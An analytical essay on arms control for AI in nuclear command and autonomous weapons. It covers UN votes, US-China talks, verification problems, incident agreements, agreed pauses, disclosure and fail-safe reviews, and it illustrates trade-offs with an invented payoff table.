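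The American, British and French statements come closest to covering early warning and advice. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* quotes the Franco-British promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review uses similar words. An officer who checks a warning helps to inform a decision, so the promise should apply to that work too. But the wording doesn't specify how much the officer must do, so reading out a program's conclusion might be enough.

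Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their promise does not specify when a person has to decide. A leader could program a machine in peacetime to retaliate if the capital were destroyed, and then claim that a human had made the decision. The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would have worked this way. An effective ban would have to require a human decision after the attack begins, but a government that fears decapitation cannot count on being able to make one.

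In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without meaningful human control. It did not pass. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a declaration, because legislators can trace the spending and question officials. But it would bind only the United States, which has secure submarines and little reason to automate launch.

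### The votes at the United Nations

In its December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out these policies. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

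The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although four had already made their own promises about human control. The Assembly went further than those promises by asking governments to publish how they keep control.

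The United States may also object to UN oversight in general. On the same day in November 2025, a committee of the Assembly approved both the nuclear resolution and a broader one on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against the broader resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control of a critical technology. It was explaining its vote on the broader resolution, so the warning only hints at the reason for its vote on the nuclear one.

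The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. In October, the United Nations launched a separate initiative on military AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The nuclear-armed states have so far stayed out of the strictest forum, the conference of the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons. On 4 December, those countries called for human control of the weapons that remain, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

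### From Washington to Shenzhen

The most active talks in late 2026 were between the United States and China. At a White House meeting in September, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they still agreed at the meeting to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) adds that they wanted to do so "as soon as possible". By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Russian magazine Profil.

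The day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. One requires that humans always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says only that AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Phalanx guns on American warships would violate the first version but probably not the second. The second also permits the small automatic exchanges that would grow into a flash war, because no single shot would count as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

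Talks among all the nuclear powers have achieved less. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice, and that they had no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account.

### Rules for conventional weapons

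The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to test military AI, train its users to recognise automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration. The first draft included human control of nuclear decisions, but the endorsed version does not.

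After 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, states meeting in Geneva committed on 21 November 2026 to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition weakened the text and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The talks were held under a convention on conventional weapons, so the new rules may not apply to nuclear launch at all.

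The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one state can block a text that nearly everyone else supports. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, and 163 states have backed one on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But a rule that the main military powers reject would do little for stability between them.

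### Who gives up what?

Rivals that automate unequally would give up different things under the same limit. A state that leads in conventional automation would lose an advantage, while a state that fears a strike on its leadership would lose what it regards as insurance against one.

Suppose State A has secure submarines and fast conventional weapons that could destroy State B's command posts. B has automated part of its nuclear launch because it doubts it could retaliate otherwise. In invented units, A would gain 5 if B ended its automated launch, but B would lose 6. B would gain 7 if A gave up its ability to strike command posts quickly, but A would lose 4.

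| Invented limit, the same for both states | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| No automated launch | +5 | −6 |
| No fast strikes on command posts | −4 | +7 |
| Both limits together | +1 | +1 |

The first two limits set the same terms for both states, but in each case one state bears the whole burden and would refuse. Both states gain from the package. Most existing promises resemble the first row, since they concern nuclear launch and offer a vulnerable state nothing in return. The Geneva talks are closer to the second row.

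This arithmetic does not explain how states have voted. The United States would lose little from a ban on automated launch, but it opposed the UN resolution. Its officials may have cared more about the precedent than about the limit.

The package also depends on trust. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability p, A's expected result is 5p − 4, so A should agree only if p is above 80%. B's threshold is 86%. Each would have to be very confident that the other will keep its promise, even though compliance is hard to observe.

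A government that accepts openly unequal limits also has to defend them at home. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have only three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. A package of identical rules would be easier to defend, even if each rule mainly restricted one side.

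### How could a rival check?

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles because a missile is a physical object. To confirm that a person controls a launch system, they would need answers to several harder questions:

1. Does the program require human approval before it sends an order?
2. Is the program they examined the one that runs in the command post?
3. Could the owner change it after they leave?
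4. Can the officer really refuse, or will the order go out by another route?

Inspectors would need access to the code to answer the first two questions properly, but that access could also show a rival how to attack the system. Building human control into hardware would partly solve this problem. If a transmitter had no power until an officer turned a key, inspectors could examine the key and the wiring without seeing any software. But they could not rule out a second transmitter somewhere else.

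Repeated inspections help only if there is something to find when inspectors visit. If each inspection had an independent 20% chance of discovering a hidden automatic mode, ten would have an 89% chance of discovering it at least once. But if Perimeter has a fully automatic mode, as Khalin writes, leaders could leave it switched off until a crisis. Inspectors might then correctly confirm every year that officers were in control, without learning whether officers would still be in control during a war.

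The way a rule defines the systems it covers can also leave a gap. CNAS points out that governments around 1900 foresaw some of the dangers of aircraft and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that followed. A rule about AI could instead miss older technology. Russia's Perimeter system dates from the 1970s and needs no machine learning to pass on an order. The General Assembly's request for published policies covers only command systems that use AI, so Russia could argue that the request does not apply to Perimeter.

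Some Cold War restraint lasted without formal inspection. CNAS mentions apparent tacit restraint by the United States and the Soviet Union over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. A state may keep a promise because it does not want the forbidden weapon, which is probably the best reason to believe the American promise on nuclear launch. That reason applies less to a state whose leaders fear being killed in a surprise attack.

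### What a launch pledge leaves out

A state could keep a strict promise that humans will decide on launch and still automate most of what leads up to that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's work, including its interpretation of large flows of data. This use of AI is compatible with every American promise about human control, because a person would still give the order.

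Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that such control is meaningful if leaders depend on an AI assessment or must decide too quickly to question it. Rules that give leaders more time to decide might therefore do more to prevent a false launch than limits on automation. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. In the earlier model of how long alarms take to resolve, waiting 15 minutes instead of five would cut the share of alarms still unresolved from about 19% to 0.7%, whether or not software helped raise them.

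A state that promises to wait before launching could lose many missiles if it keeps them in silos, but it would give up very little if most of its warheads are on submarines. The promise is also as hard to check as one about software, since a president could reverse it with a telephone call. Even so, a government can benefit from waiting even when its rival does not, because it becomes less likely to start a war by accident.

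### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Other measures do not require the two sides to have similar forces. CNAS cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of cooperation to avoid miscalculation. The two navies agreed to keep well clear of each other's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them, and to give warning of dangerous exercises. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the size or type of either fleet.

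States could write similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft. A craft under automatic control could broadcast a signal that identifies it as uncrewed. Both states could publish a minimum distance between craft and how their own will respond if another comes closer. After a malfunction, the owner would notify the other state within an agreed time and keep the craft's records for a joint review.

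Such an agreement would work mainly by limiting feedback. Greater distances would lead to fewer first shots, and rules against a machine's response being more severe than the provocation would keep its gain at or below 1. The signal would help human crews interpret a strange manoeuvre. An early report of a malfunction would give both governments a reason not to retaliate, as the possible malfunction did in Leys' scenario about the Turkish jet.

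The 1972 agreement, however, set no fixed distance, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant. A program needs a specific distance. If two boats approach each other at 40 knots each and people need five minutes to step in, the boats must react when they are still about 12 km apart. Such a rule might work on the open ocean but not in a crowded strait. For aircraft, the distance would be many times greater.

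A rival can also learn from a published rule how far it can go. If a boat will not fire until another comes within 2 km, the rival can keep its own boats at 2.1 km all day and block a port. A state could also disguise an attack as a malfunction, probably more easily once the two governments had agreed to forgive malfunctions. Rules for peacetime encounters offer little protection once governments have decided to fight. The agreement would be most useful between forces that meet often and want to avoid a clash, as in the South China Sea.

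### Hotlines and pauses

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could reduce the danger of false alarms and unexplained actions. A government could use it to say that a drone had malfunctioned or that an alert was a response to a computer fault. The two sides need not be equally automated for this to work, and the less automated side might benefit more, since it may understand its rival's systems less well.

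A telephone call cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts 14 seconds. It can help only before the next round, or when people on one side are already slowing the exchange. The government that calls must also know what its own machines have done, and finding out may take hours.

States may not use a communication channel even when they have one. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the US defense secretary. Messages can also fail to reach the people who need them, as happened with Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch.

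An agreed pause would directly interrupt the feedback between the two sides' automated forces. Because no central operator could halt the fighting, each side would have to program its own forces to stop. For example, the rivals could agree that once they lose a combined ten craft within a minute, for the next 30 minutes their automated weapons in the area may only intercept incoming fire. Leaders would have time to talk, and both sides could keep defending themselves.

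An aggressor could exploit the threshold by destroying nine craft, waiting a minute and repeating the attack. It could destroy 90 craft in about ten minutes this way without causing a pause. A limit on total losses over a day would prevent this, but minor accidents would then cause more pauses. The two sides might also count differently, since sensors can miss a loss or mistake a decoy for a real craft. One side would then stop while the other continued to attack.

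The faster side would also give up more by accepting a pause. Without one, it might win within minutes, while a half-hour pause would give the slower side time to move its forces and consult its leaders. The faster side might accept this if it feared losing control more than losing its lead, but it would have little reason to during a war it expected to win.

States could build pauses into their own forces without waiting for an agreement. For example, a navy could require human approval for any strike after its automated ships had fired a certain number of times. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak that one state adopted alone would reduce the risk of a chain of automatic replies ending in a nuclear launch. But a government that feared decapitation would worry that the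 firebreak might stop it from retaliating after a real attack.

### Should states disclose where they use AI?

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. As an early step, a state could disclose which tasks software performs, such as sorting satellite data, and which only people perform, without revealing any code.

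A government that does not know what its rival has automated may assume the worst, fear an attack, and delegate more of its own authority to automated systems. In the CSIS wargames, players who knew nothing about the rival's level of AI chose stronger conventional strikes once fighting had begun.

States have good reasons to limit what they disclose about their automation. A list of automated functions would show hackers what to target. A vulnerable state might reveal that its warning system was slow, and a leading state might reveal how to counter its advantage. Full disclosure could also make a first strike more tempting by confirming that the rival was weak, a risk that the laboratory game by Abbink and colleagues illustrates.

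A narrower statement would carry less risk. A government could declare that no program in its command network can send a launch order without a human action after the attack begins. This would reassure a rival without revealing how fast or how well the network works. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe the statement, but if it were false, a defector or a leaked document could disprove it more easily than a vague one.

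### National fail-safe reviews

Williams recommends that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways accidents, misjudgments or unauthorised acts could lead to their use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants new reviews to cover AI in intelligence, targeting and decision support as well as in launch.

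A state can review its own launch system without its rival's cooperation and keep the results secret. In the false-alarm model, a pair with one automated side and one human-run side could expect 0.0022 false launches a year, 0.0020 of them caused by the automated side. If a review halved the automated side's failure rate, the total would fall to 0.0012, and the rival would be almost twice as safe without changing anything. Halving the human-run side's failure rate would reduce the total only to 0.0021, so reviews matter most for whichever side automates more.

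However, the states that most need an independent review may be the least likely to allow one. A ruler who automates out of distrust of the armed forces is unlikely to let outsiders look for faults in the system. Williams also warns that older reviews assumed that engineers could test a system adequately and that it would behave as designed. Those assumptions may not hold for AI, so a review could give officials false confidence.

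A review that a rival never hears about can prevent a malfunction but cannot ease the rival's fears. Governments could announce that they had completed a review and describe its method. The United States did not have to wait for Russia or China to do so first. Governments could also exchange lessons from accidents that were already public.

### Making retaliation more secure

More survivable forces would weaken a vulnerable state's reason for wanting automation. If better submarines and command posts made its retaliation likely to succeed with people in charge, automation could add little, and the state would sacrifice much less by promising to give it up. Its rival would also gain less from striking first.

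The improvement has to address the particular loss a government fears. Submarines protect weapons, but a government that automates because it expects to lose its leaders or communications would need mobile command posts, backup links or clear rules for succession. Mobile missiles can make the problem worse if their crews lose contact and the government delegates launch authority to them, as the Institute for the Study of War suggests North Korea might.

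These forces are expensive and take years to build. They could also add to an arms race, especially since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Schelling's arithmetic suggests that larger arsenals can still reduce the incentive to strike first, but a rival may notice only the added missiles and overlook that effect.

A state with secure forces could help by leaving its rival's submarines and command posts alone, or even by helping the rival improve its warning system, as Schelling suggested. It would have to accept that the rival could always retaliate. American planners have often been reluctant to accept this because they also want to limit damage to the United States if deterrence fails.
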